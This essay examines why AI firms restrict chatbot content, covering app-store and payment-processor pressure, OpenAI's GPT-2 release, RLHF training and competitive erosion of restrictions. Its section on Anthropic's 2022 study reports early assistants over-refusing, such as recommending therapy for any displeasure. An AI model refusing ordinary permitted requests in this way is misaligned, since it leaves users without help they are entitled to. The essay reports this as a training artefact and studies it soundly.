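Apple negotiated over Grok for weeks, but it had been less patient with other apps. The senators pointed to ICEBlock and Red Dot, apps that let people report where they had seen immigration officers. Apple and Google had removed them under pressure from the Department of Homeland Security, although such reports are legal. iDrop News' *Is Apple's 'Safe' App Store a Myth?* notes that the removal was slower than the senators implied, since ICEBlock had been in Apple's store for at least three months. Still, once the government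 complained, Apple did not give ICEBlock several chances to submit a better version.

One likely reason is the developer's size and influence. Removing X would have affected many users and started a public fight with Musk, whose company xAI was already suing Apple, having accused it in August 2025 of favouring ChatGPT in the App Store. Removing Grok could have given xAI's lawyers another argument. The maker of a small app has little leverage over Apple. This doesn't prove that Apple was lenient with Grok, because fixing a popular app may protect more people than removing it, especially when the same chatbot is available on a website.

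The stores also have a financial reason to hesitate over removing apps. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent letters to Apple and Google about "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The letters named eight apps in Apple's store and five in Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). MacRumors (2026) reports that Chiu believed the two companies had collected millions of dollars in fees from such apps. A store that earns a little from each app and nothing from removing it may not search very hard for apps to remove. The fees are unlikely to explain a deliberate decision to keep the apps, because they are tiny for companies of this size.

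The stores have also had trouble finding the apps, or say they have. 404 Media reported that Apple removed three image generators that advertised nonconsensual nudes, but only after the site's journalists sent Apple the links. 404 Media's *Apple's Huge "Dual Use" Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away* describes how a face-swapping app can be listed in the store as a joke for friends but advertised on Reddit as a way to make fake nudes. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores by hand and found that 109 could make such images, according to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026).

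Difficulty can't excuse all of the stores' lapses. In April 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, typed words such as "nudify" and "undress" into the Apple and Google stores' search boxes, as anyone at Apple could have done, and found apps that could digitally undress people. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) reported that the two companies were also running ads for similar apps. The group had already warned both companies about dozens of such apps in January.

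A gatekeeper's written rules are a poor guide to how it will act. Apple and Google tend to act when a journalist, researcher or official names a particular app. Their enforcement depends on much the same bad publicity that AI firms fear, and it has the same gaps.

### New rules for fakes and companions

On 16 October 2026, Apple revised its App Store guidelines. The section on user-generated content now expressly covers intimate images made with AI without the subject's consent, according to ifeng's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026), a Chinese report that translates the new text. Developers must prevent such images and remove any that appear. Apple can remove an app that lacks adequate safeguards or whose developer doesn't fix a violation after a warning.

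A second change lets Apple expel developers from its programme, as well as remove their apps, when an app passes review as something harmless and later turns on a nudifying feature. The revision mostly made existing bans more explicit. Apple had always prohibited hidden features, and it said that pornography and nonconsensual intimate images were already forbidden too, according to Kommersant's *Apple усилит борьбу с приложениями для «раздевания» людей на фотографиях* (2026).

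Apple changed its rules after a year of critical reports about the App Store, according to Mendes's *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (2026), but by then it also had a legal reason to act. California prohibits knowingly facilitating nonconsensual deepfake pornography or recklessly aiding it, and a 2025 law lets victims sue intermediaries. Chiu relied on these laws in the letters and threatened civil penalties, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026). Apple answered that it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts. A private company's demand on an AI firm may therefore stem from a law aimed at that company, though the AI firm cannot easily tell when this is the case, and often it doesn't matter to the firm.

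On 2 November, Apple told developers that any app offering a virtual companion for "sexual or romantic content" would be rated at least 18+, the same as dating apps. Developers must declare such features by 12 January 2027. The rating applies even if romance is only a small part of the app (Tech Times UK, *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule*, 2026). A company that wants teenage customers will therefore have a strong reason to make its characters refuse to flirt. It is less clear whether Apple would apply the rule to a general chatbot that sometimes plays a lover.

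Talkie, a companion app from the Shanghai company MiniMax, was rated 18+ in both stores, but Apple still removed it worldwide. Users could simply state their own age, and ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism collected accounts from parents in Australia and the United States whose children had had sexual or abusive conversations with the app's characters. Apple acted after the reporters asked it for comment, and gave sexual content as the reason, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026).

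Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Pulls MiniMax AI Chatbot From App Store Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026), dates Talkie's removal to the last full week of November. But *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a tracking service found the app had disappeared between 17 and 18 November from all 51 national stores that sold it. That would mean Apple acted about a week before the investigation was published.

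Removal from Apple's store could do a company serious harm. Talkie had about 11 million monthly users in October 2026, and together with its Chinese version, Xingye, it had brought in more than 60% of MiniMax's income in 2024, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally Over Alleged Inappropriate Messages* (2026). But the app kept working on iPhones that already had it, so Apple could keep new iPhone users from finding Talkie but couldn't change how its characters behaved for existing ones. Talkie's website also kept working, and the app remained on Google Play, where people had downloaded it more than 50 million times.

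### Civitai and the card companies

A website doesn't need Apple's permission, but it usually needs to take card payments. Visa and Mastercard set rules for the banks and processors that handle a merchant's payments, and rarely deal with the merchant directly. They can fine a bank if its merchant breaks the rules. The bank earns little from any one website, so it has good reason to drop a risky one without waiting for a violation.

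Since 2021 Mastercard has required banks to make sure that adult sites check the age and consent of everyone shown and review material before publishing it. These rules work for sites with real performers, but an AI-generated woman has no ID to check and can't sign a consent form. The site must instead show that she isn't based on a real person who would have refused. A processor may find it simpler to refuse payments for such pictures.

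Civitai is a website where people share open-weight image models and the pictures they make with them, many of which are sexual. In April 2025 it banned several kinds of legal fantasy, including depictions of incest, and told users that its payment companies had demanded stricter rules. Its card processor still stopped serving it on 20 May, and users had to pay by other means, such as cryptocurrency. Civitai said that payment companies considered AI sites with adult content too risky even when the content was legal and moderated.

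A few days later Civitai also banned models designed to imitate real people. It cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act, which Donald Trump had signed on 19 May and which made publishing intimate deepfakes without consent a federal crime. It also said the payment companies it was negotiating with required the change. The ban went further than the Act because it also covered non-sexual portraits.

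Civitai is the clearest case of a payment company changing what an AI site would carry, because the site had resisted such restrictions for years and had an obvious commercial reason to do so. But the restrictions applied only to the website, so anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using it at home without paying anyone.

### Could gatekeepers explain the first restrictions?

ChatGPT launched as a website on 30 November 2022 and refused some requests from its first day. OpenAI didn't release an iPhone app until 18 May 2023, and an Android app followed in July. DALL·E 2, which had even stricter rules, was also a website. Apple's app review therefore can't have required either product's original restrictions.

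The app stores also had no special rules for AI that OpenAI could copy when it published its nine categories in November 2021. Apple's *App Store Review Guideline updates now available* (2022), published five weeks before ChatGPT's launch, changed the rule on sexual content to deal with "hookup" apps and prostitution. Google's AI policy came almost a year after ChatGPT.

OpenAI could still have been anticipating the app stores' rules, since it may have planned an iPhone app from the beginning and some of its customers had apps in the stores long before it did. But the content of its own rules doesn't fit this explanation well. Apple and OpenAI both restricted sexual, hateful and violent material, as nearly every large internet company does. OpenAI also banned political campaigning, while Apple says it welcomes "all points of view" and generally exempts professional satirists from its rule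 on mean-spirited content. DALL·E 2's rules also barred images of ballot boxes and people with minor illnesses, which no store would have rejected it for.

Payment companies are a slightly more likely source of the restrictions than app stores, because OpenAI was charging developers for GPT-3 years before it had an app. But they have little interest in most of what OpenAI banned, and there is no public sign that any of them asked it for anything. Microsoft could have done OpenAI more damage than any card network, because it had invested in the company and ran OpenAI's models on its own computers. However, Microsoft's Bing chatbot was less guarded than ChatGPT, so Microsoft was probably not the source of the restrictions.

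Midjourney, an image generator that opened to the public in 2022, may be an exception. It ran at first inside the chat service Discord and asked users to keep their pictures suitable for teenagers. Discord had blocked adult servers in its iPhone app in 2021, apparently to satisfy Apple. An image generator that allowed pornography would have been awkward to run on Discord. Midjourney's founders may have preferred tame pictures anyway, since most users could see each other's work in shared channels.

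Pressure from Apple or Google probably doesn't explain why Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika outside Italy as well as inside it in February 2023. Both companies' rules against sexual content applied wherever the app was sold. But in March Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February, and Replika stayed in both stores. Luka could hardly have done that if Apple or Google had demanded the removal.

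## Did firms act from conviction, or to keep regulators away?

OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, when it had no product on sale and no court, app store or card network was forcing it to. It may have acted from conviction, believing that the model could do harm. Once AI firms had customers, they may also have restricted their models because a well-behaved chatbot sells better. Or they may have hoped to avoid legislation by restraining themselves first.

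### The Charter and GPT-2

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In April 2018 it published a Charter for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as largely independent systems that do most paid work better than people. OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power." It also promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. It expected to publish less of its research in future because of safety and security concerns.

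Ten months after publishing the Charter, OpenAI did publish less, which is some evidence that it meant what it wrote. But the Charter is about AGI and doesn't mention hate speech, pornography or any other kind of text. OpenAI also used it politically from the start. Clark (2018) testified to Congress for OpenAI the month the Charter came out. He called for closer contact between policymakers and researchers and ended his testimony with a copy of the Charter.

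In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It had built four versions but released only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Larger models generally write better. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

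OpenAI used the nine months to look for misuse. Its staff watched online forums where people had organized disinformation and hate campaigns. Four outside institutions studied the model, including Cornell University, which tested how readily readers believed its text, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute. OpenAI found people discussing misuse, but hardly any of them had the skill to carry it out, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought that media attention after OpenAI's announcement had prompted the discussions. They acknowledged that they could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals.

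OpenAI's decision to withhold its new model is the best early evidence that a firm acted from conviction. OpenAI gave up the credit researchers get for sharing a new model, sold nothing in its place, and relaxed the restriction after finding little misuse. It also had another reason to relax it, because other people were copying the model and by November withholding the files protected very little. Students at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to show that they could, and a student in Munich had built a copy but decided not to publish it.

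Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating GPT-2's danger to attract attention, and delaying the release did make the model famous. But *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, describes the staged release as an attempt to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It also recommends that a neutral board choose who gets early access, since outside testers may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), some experts still recommended releasing models in stages, but this is hard to do. Stability AI let people use Stable Diffusion on the company's computers before releasing the files, and someone leaked the files within 12 days.

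In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect, but credited it with leading OpenAI to its strategy of releasing systems gradually and learning from each release. By 2026 OpenAI wanted to give users more freedom, so it suited the company to argue that its early fears had been excessive. Still, Altman treated the fear as sincere, and the 2019 report supports him, since few companies would spend nine months monitoring extremist forums just for show.

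### The length cap and the ban on adult content

OpenAI worried about fake news with GPT-2 and again with GPT-3, so it capped the length of GPT-3's outputs. The cap turned out to make little difference. By March 2022, OpenAI thought short posts that amplify misleading content might be the greater danger, and it was also catching other kinds of misuse, such as medical spam.

The length cap is hard to explain by money or publicity. It made the product less useful, and newspapers had not complained that GPT-3's answers were too long. A company trying to impress legislators would also have had little reason to disclose that its safeguard didn't work. OpenAI seems to have believed its own mistaken forecast.

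OpenAI's explanation for banning adult content in November 2021 is less convincing. It said its system couldn't reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, and that it intended to allow acceptable uses in some categories as its filters improved. If so, OpenAI didn't object to sexual content itself, and the ban was temporary. Nine months after the ban, it gave developers a free filter that detected sexual text, but it kept the ban. The explanation could still be true, because recognizing a sexual passage is much easier than knowing whether someone wants it for a novel or to harass a colleague.

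OpenAI's inability to tell harmful text from harmless text doesn't explain why it banned sexual content in particular, because the same reason would justify banning almost anything. Its system also couldn't tell a friendly business email from the first message of a fraud, yet OpenAI let people write business emails. The dispute over AI Dungeon a few months earlier, or Facebook's example, explains the choice better.

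### Training on human feedback

A plain language model such as the original GPT-3 continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which did what users asked. GPT-3 first learned to imitate sample answers to about 13,000 prompts, many of which customers had sent to OpenAI. The roughly 40 contractors who wrote the sample answers then ranked four to nine of the model's answers at a time. A second model, called the reward model, scored replies, and OpenAI adjusted GPT-3 to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from what it had learned by imitation. OpenAI later used much the same method for ChatGPT.

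Ranking collects opinions efficiently, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model learns scores that predict those comparisons. If answer A scores *d* points more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). That chance is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by one point, and about 88% when it leads by two.

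A model trained on human ratings learns whatever the raters reward, so a firm that wants refusals has to instruct its raters to prefer them.

### What InstructGPT would still write

InstructGPT was a better product than GPT-3. Raters preferred its answers 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks that required working only from a given text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. Training the largest version took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed.

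But InstructGPT would write nearly anything. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation because these were "what we really care about." InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic output than GPT-3 when users asked for respectful text, but more when they asked for toxic text. Ouyang and colleagues called this tendency to follow users' instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of their models and planned to work on refusals later.

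So commercial success did not require refusals, at least in early 2022. The desire for a better product explains why firms stopped their models from volunteering insults or pornography, as GPT-3 sometimes did. The raters recorded whether an answer would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. That desire doesn't so easily explain why a firm would refuse somebody who had asked for an insult, since that person doesn't get what they wanted.

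However, the paying customer is often not the person typing. A bank will want the chatbot on its website to refuse requests for dirty jokes. Some refusals therefore improve the product for business customers, though they mostly make it worse for a novelist paying for a writing tool.

OpenAI wrote in its 2022 review that the InstructGPT models "were not originally motivated by commercial considerations." It had built them to make progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and then found that developers overwhelmingly preferred them. This is believable, since OpenAI's alignment team ran the project. But nobody can infer the motive from the result, because a sincere safety researcher and a good product manager would both have trained InstructGPT. Similarly, to prevent spam, OpenAI limited how fast customers could use the model, and the limits turned out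 to help customers control their spending.

### Anthropic's measured trade-off

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In April 2022, when it had no chatbot on the market, the company published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a study of training a model to be both helpful and harmless. The study used two separate sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, workers asked the model for assistance and picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke it, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, which the model then learned to avoid.

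They trained reward models on different mixtures of the two sets, from all helpful to all harmless in steps of 10%. A reward model trained on only one set did far worse than chance at predicting people's choices in the other, because a model trained only to reward helpfulness will give its highest score to the reply with the best plan for robbing the bank. Reward models trained on a mixture did reasonably well on both.

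Early versions of the assistant were so cautious that they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Bai and colleagues blamed the way they had collected the data. A reply such as "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and scores very well on harmlessness. Since workers had always picked the worse reply, the data also lacked examples of very good responses to dangerous requests, such as explaining the problem and talking the person out of it. Using more helpfulness prompts in training partly fixed this. Over-refusal can therefore result from the training method, even if no manager wants it.

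The trade-off was smaller for larger models. When Anthropic gave harmlessness ten times the weight in training, the smallest reward model became 7.4% less accurate on helpfulness, while the largest, with 52 billion parameters, became only 1.5% less accurate. Larger assistants also did better on most standard tests after the training than before it. The researchers concluded that there was little reason to release a model without such training. That is close to a commercial argument for the training, but it compares a trained assistant with an untrained model. A firm interested only in sales would compare the trained assistant with one trained purely to help, like InstructGPT.

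*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that training for both helpfulness and harmlessness still produces a conflict between the two. But it also found that reward models trained on harmlessness were better at giving low scores to answers that look helpful but are imprecise or misleading. Some safety training therefore improves quality in ways that customers would notice.

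In early 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic used nearly the same technique under the same laws, but OpenAI, which had paying customers, put helpfulness first, while Anthropic, which had none, trained its model to refuse some requests. If refusals had mainly served to please customers, one would expect the reverse. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic may have been thinking of future customers and OpenAI could rely on its filter and its reviews of applications, but it is still some evidence that Anthropic acted from conviction. In 2024, Klyman counted 69 prohibited uses in Anthropic's policy, compared with 46 each for OpenAI and Cohere. Anthropic's list was the longest among companies that did not release their models' files, though a firm without conviction could also publish a long list.

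### Restraint as a way to prevent a law

Economists had already studied a similar puzzle in environmental policy, where companies began cutting pollution that no law required them to cut. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, found the sudden shift to voluntary protection strange, "if not downright suspicious." One innocent explanation was that pollution is a sign of waste, so reducing it saves money. This resembles the product explanation for well-behaved chatbots.

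*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a less innocent motive for voluntary restraint, which is to head off a law. In the model, people who want a law must spend time and money informing themselves, organizing and lobbying. Firms move first and can voluntarily offer some restraint. The public then decides whether campaigning for a law is still worthwhile.

To use invented numbers, suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and a successful campaign for it would cost the public 60. If firms do nothing, campaigning leaves the public 40 better off, so it campaigns. If firms voluntarily provide restraint worth 45, the law would add only 55, less than the campaign costs, so the public does not campaign. Firms will therefore offer only slightly more than 40, if that costs them less than fighting the campaign and obeying the law.

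The public gains something in this model, because firms keep campaigners out of politics by making them better off, whereas a company usually keeps competitors out of its market by making entry less attractive. The model also predicts that firms will restrain themselves more when campaigning becomes easier. Maxwell and colleagues tested this on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases more where the threat had grown.

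### Observations that would separate the motives

The three explanations lead to different expectations:

| Observation | Conviction | Better product | Preventing a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| When restrictions begin | When staff foresee a danger | When customers want them | When a law becomes likely |
| What firms restrict | What staff think dangerous | What buyers dislike | What campaigners and legislators worry about |
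| A restriction costs sales | The firm keeps it | The firm drops it | The firm keeps it while a law threatens |
| A danger proves exaggerated | The firm relaxes the rule | It depends on sales | The firm waits until legislators lose interest |

The GPT-2 case matches the conviction column in nearly every row. The strategic restraint model explains it poorly, because hardly any legislators were thinking about language models in February 2019. The model explains OpenAI's restrictions in November 2021 somewhat better, because the European Commission had already proposed the AI Act. But a firm hoping to make that law unnecessary would have copied its prohibitions, and OpenAI did not copy them in its list of forbidden content.

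Internal documents would be better evidence than any of this, especially notes of meetings where managers discussed what a content rule would do for safety, sales or the company's standing in Washington. The lawsuits against OpenAI may eventually make some public. Without them, the best evidence is whether a firm relaxes its rules when the threat of a law recedes, which would suggest that it adopted them to keep regulators away rather than from conviction.

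### The promises of 2022 and 2023

On 2 June 2022 three competitors, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, published joint recommendations. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) says companies should prohibit harmful uses such as spam, fraud and astroturfing, enforce the prohibitions, document their models' weaknesses and share what they learn about misuse. It also says they should treat the people who review model outputs with respect and let them opt out of tasks. Sama had ended its labelling work for OpenAI four months earlier.

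Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent statements supporting the recommendations, and VentureBeat saw signs of a consensus in the industry. The recommendations don't mention legislation, though this looks like the sort of self-regulation that might persuade a government to wait. They were loose enough to suit both OpenAI and AI21, whose rules differed a good deal. They listed approving applications as one possible way to enforce the rules, but OpenAI stopped requiring approval in October.

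In May 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical" and proposed licensing and testing AI models before their release, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Cheddar reported that, under his proposal, an agency would license the most powerful systems and could "take that license away."

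OpenAI asked for a licensing agency, which a company trying to prevent all regulation would not do. Critics suspected that it wanted licences because it could easily afford one and smaller rivals could not. That would also be self-interest, but it isn't what Maxwell and colleagues describe. The proposal would have applied only to the most powerful systems, so companies would still have decided whether an ordinary chatbot could write erotica or praise a politician. Asking also carried little risk, since Congress rarely passes laws on technology quickly. Two years later Altman told senators that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down," as Fortune (2025) reported. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or he may have been responding to a change of opinion in Washington.

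The White House commitments of July 2023 best fit the explanation that firms acted to keep regulators away. Seven companies signed at first, eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting the models' files from theft and developing ways to mark AI-generated pictures and sound. The companies intended to keep to them until regulations on the same issues came into force. That wording presents the commitments as temporary, but having them in place also makes it easier for legislators to delay regulation.

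The commitments included very little content restriction. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it didn't apply to the ones people were using. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the text into 30 specific actions, none of which is to refuse a particular kind of request.

Wang and colleagues then checked whether each company's own public documents showed that it had carried out each action by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting the models' files, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. These figures probably understate what the companies did, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish it and had good reasons to keep security measures private. Wang and colleagues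 also note that nobody can tell whether the companies did anything they would not have done anyway.

That uncertainty weakens the strategic explanation. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, firms head off a campaign for regulation by making real improvements. A promise that requires nothing of a firm and that nobody can check should deter a campaign only if people are easily reassured. Perhaps they were, but the absence of a federal licensing law has many other possible explanations. The commitments also came too late to explain the content rules, which OpenAI had been enforcing for years.

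### Critics and defenders

Critics of voluntary commitments mostly object that companies judge themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI companies define safety, decide whether they have achieved it and change their promises without consulting anyone. Klyman similarly points out that developers alone decide what their acceptable use policies allow and rarely reveal how they enforce them. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) warns of "symbolic compliance" and predicts that firms will abandon voluntary measures that become expensive.

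Defenders answer that some companies have made substantial changes. According to *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025), the most committed firms have put their principles into practice, and several have called for government oversight in high-risk areas. Supporters of self-regulation also argue that companies can react to new technology faster than governments. OpenAI, for example, switched from worrying about long articles to worrying about medical spam in less than two years, faster than any legislature would have. Percy Liang of Stanford welcomed the joint recommendations of 2022 as a first step but wanted academics and civil society involved, because he thought the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

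Neither side's argument settles the firms' motives. A company can be sincere and still judge its own work poorly. Showing that a restriction is real doesn't show that it came from conviction, because a company trying to prevent a law may have to make substantial changes.

OpenAI's stated convictions have also changed as its business has changed. In its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, it described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." It has since become a very large commercial company. Euronews (2026) compared the Charter with the principles Altman published in April 2026 and found that the new principles put more emphasis on society adapting to each new level of AI. In them, Altman promises that OpenAI will err on the side of caution when the effects are uncertain and relax constraints as evidence comes in, which is roughly what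 it did with GPT-2. He doesn't repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to building AGI. He wrote instead that OpenAI expects it will at times need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

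## When does competition wear down a voluntary restriction?

A firm that restricts its chatbot loses some customers to rivals that don't. It may keep the restriction if it has more to fear from a scandal than to gain from those customers. But that comparison can change when a rival loosens its restrictions first, even if nobody at the firm has changed their mind about the content.

### An invented example

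Suppose an AI firm does not let its chatbot write erotica. Dropping the restriction would earn the firm $40 million a year (all figures here are invented) but add five percentage points to the yearly chance of a scandal costing it $1 billion. That added risk is an expected loss of $50 million a year, so the firm keeps the restriction.

Then a rival drops its own restriction, and customers who want erotica start to leave the firm. Dropping its restriction too would now win the firm new customers and keep the ones it is about to lose, so its gain rises to $70 million. The expected loss is still $50 million, so the firm drops the restriction.

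A gatekeeper can prevent competition from wearing down a restriction. If an app store threatens to remove the offending firm's app, as Apple threatened to remove Grok, a scandal might cost the firm $2 billion instead of $1 billion. The expected loss is then $100 million, and the firm keeps its restriction whatever its rivals do.

With these numbers, neither firm wants to drop the restriction first, so the first to do so is likely to be a company with less reputation to lose. If a scandal would cost a little-known start-up only $300 million, its expected loss is $15 million, and it will drop the restriction for any larger gain. A large firm might also go first by mistake. If it thinks the extra chance of a scandal is three points instead of five, it will expect to lose only $30 million.

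The example so far assumes that the firm at fault bears the whole cost of a scandal. In practice, customers and legislators often blame the whole industry, as *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out. Suppose there are two firms and 40% of the $1 billion cost falls on the one that did nothing wrong. A firm that drops its restriction now expects to lose only $30 million, so it gains by doing so even if its rival keeps its own.

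The table gives one firm's yearly result in millions of dollars, compared with what it would earn if both firms kept the restriction:

| Who pays for a scandal | Only this firm drops the restriction | Only its rival does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm at fault pays everything | −10 | −30 | −10 |
| The other firm pays 40% | +10 | −50 | −10 |

Either way, both firms end up $10 million worse off than if neither had dropped the restriction. If the firm at fault pays the whole cost, a firm that trusts its rival has no reason to drop the restriction, but if the firms share the cost, each does better by dropping it, whatever the other does.

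An app store's penalty works better than bad publicity here because it falls only on the offender. If the second billion dollars of losses comes from removal from the store, the firm at fault bears all of it plus 60% of the first billion. Its expected loss is $80 million, still more than the $70 million it could gain.

Some customers, such as banks and schools, will also pay for a more restricted chatbot. If the firm's rival loosens its restrictions, some of these customers will switch to the firm. If they are worth $25 million a year, the firm would gain only $45 million by following the rival, which is less than the expected loss. The two firms then split the market, one selling a permissive chatbot and the other a cautious one.

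### Why competing AI firms may neglect safety

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made a similar argument about AI safety in general in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. All three worked at OpenAI, which was still withholding the full version of GPT-2. They were mainly concerned with whether firms would test their systems properly, study the likely effects on society and delay a release if necessary.

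In most industries, customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to make safe products. Askell and colleagues thought these reasons were weaker for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is, and even its maker may not know. Much of the harm falls on people who neither made nor bought the product. Little regulation was aimed at AI in 2019, and a company that disliked one country's rules could move to another.

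Competition is more likely to wear down a voluntary restriction if being first is valuable. A company that cuts its testing can release its product earlier, so its competitors cut their testing too in order to keep up. Each company ends up about as far ahead or behind as before, but all of them are selling riskier products. Drug companies also want to be first, but they don't behave like this. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure had made unsafe products too expensive.

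They also worked out when a firm should cooperate, which in this case means maintaining its safety standards. If *p* is the chance that its rival will cooperate, the firm should do so when

*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

Here *a* is the firm's result if both cooperate, *b* if only it does, *c* if only its rival does, and *d* if neither does. In the invented example in which the firm at fault pays everything, *a* is 0, *b* is −30, and *c* and *d* are both −10. The firm should keep its restriction only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same. If the firms share the cost, *b* is −50 and *c* is +10, and the firm should drop its restriction even if it is certain that its rival will keep one.

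According to Askell and colleagues, firms can therefore encourage cooperation by increasing trust or by changing any of the four results. They proposed four remedies:

- correcting false beliefs, such as the belief that rivals' interests conflict more than they do
- joint research on safety, as far as competition law allows
- more openness, for example by explaining release decisions and letting outsiders visit or test systems, so that firms can check on each other
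- rewards and penalties, such as public criticism, fines, or early access to the newest computing hardware

They acknowledged that their assumptions were pessimistic. They often treated firms as caring only about profit, although they didn't believe this. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader and sometimes do better. Firms also deal with each other repeatedly, so one that breaks an understanding has to expect retaliation.

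The argument about speed matters less for content restrictions, because a firm can add a filter without delaying a new model much. A restriction hurts a firm mainly by driving away customers. Competitors can also check each other's content restrictions more easily than each other's safety testing, since anybody can ask a chatbot for erotica. That should make it easier for firms to trust each other, but they will also find out almost immediately when a rival drops a restriction.

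### Hollywood's Production Code

American film studios adopted the Production Code in 1930, partly to forestall government censorship. Among other things, it prohibited films that ridiculed the clergy or aroused sympathy for crime. At first, studios often ignored it, and in 1931 an anonymous screenwriter told *The Hollywood Reporter* that the Code was "not even a joke any more." The office that administered it could only reason and plead with studios, and executives from other studios had the final say on appeals. Studios also badly needed money during the Depression, and racy, violent films sold tickets.

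In June 1934 the studios' trade association set up a stricter office under Joseph Breen and required every film to have its seal of approval. The major theatre chains, which the studios largely owned, agreed not to show films without one, according to Today in Civil Liberties History. A studio that broke the Code would therefore have had trouble finding theatres for the film, and studios rarely broke it for about two decades.

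Catholic leaders had also organized a boycott of "indecent" films. *Variety* estimated that about ten million Catholics would join, and Reason reports that the campaign reduced ticket sales from Boston to Los Angeles. Maltby argues in *The Production Code and the Hays Office* that self-regulation had more to do with economics than with what was in the films, and that the protest was less spontaneous than is usually thought.

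The studios began to lose control of theatres in 1948, when the Supreme Court ruled against them in an antitrust case. They had to sell their theatre chains, and the new owners could show whatever they liked. In 1952 the Court held that the First Amendment protected films, so the studios had less reason to fear government censorship. Meanwhile, television was giving families free entertainment at home, and cinemas could offer franker films than television could.

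In 1953 United Artists released *The Moon Is Blue* without a Production Code seal. The film, a comedy that discussed virginity and seduction, made money. Two years later the company released *The Man with the Golden Arm*, about a heroin addict, also without a seal. In 1956 the Motion Picture Association of America relaxed several of the Code's rules, including the ban on showing drug addiction. It replaced the Code with age ratings in 1968.

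By then the studios had more to gain from breaking the Code and less to fear, as in the invented example when a rival breaks the restriction and no gatekeeper intervenes. These changes came so close together that it is hard to say which mattered most. The Code lasted 20 years after the studios lost their theatres, so owning them can't have been the only thing that kept it in place.

### Video game ratings

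Competition from Sega led Nintendo to loosen its policy on blood in games within about a year. In September 1993 the fighting game *Mortal Kombat* came out for home consoles. Nintendo, which vetted the games for its machines, had insisted on replacing the blood with sweat. Sega let players turn the blood on with a code, and its version sold much better, though the blood may not have been the only reason. In 1994 Nintendo allowed blood in *Mortal Kombat II*.

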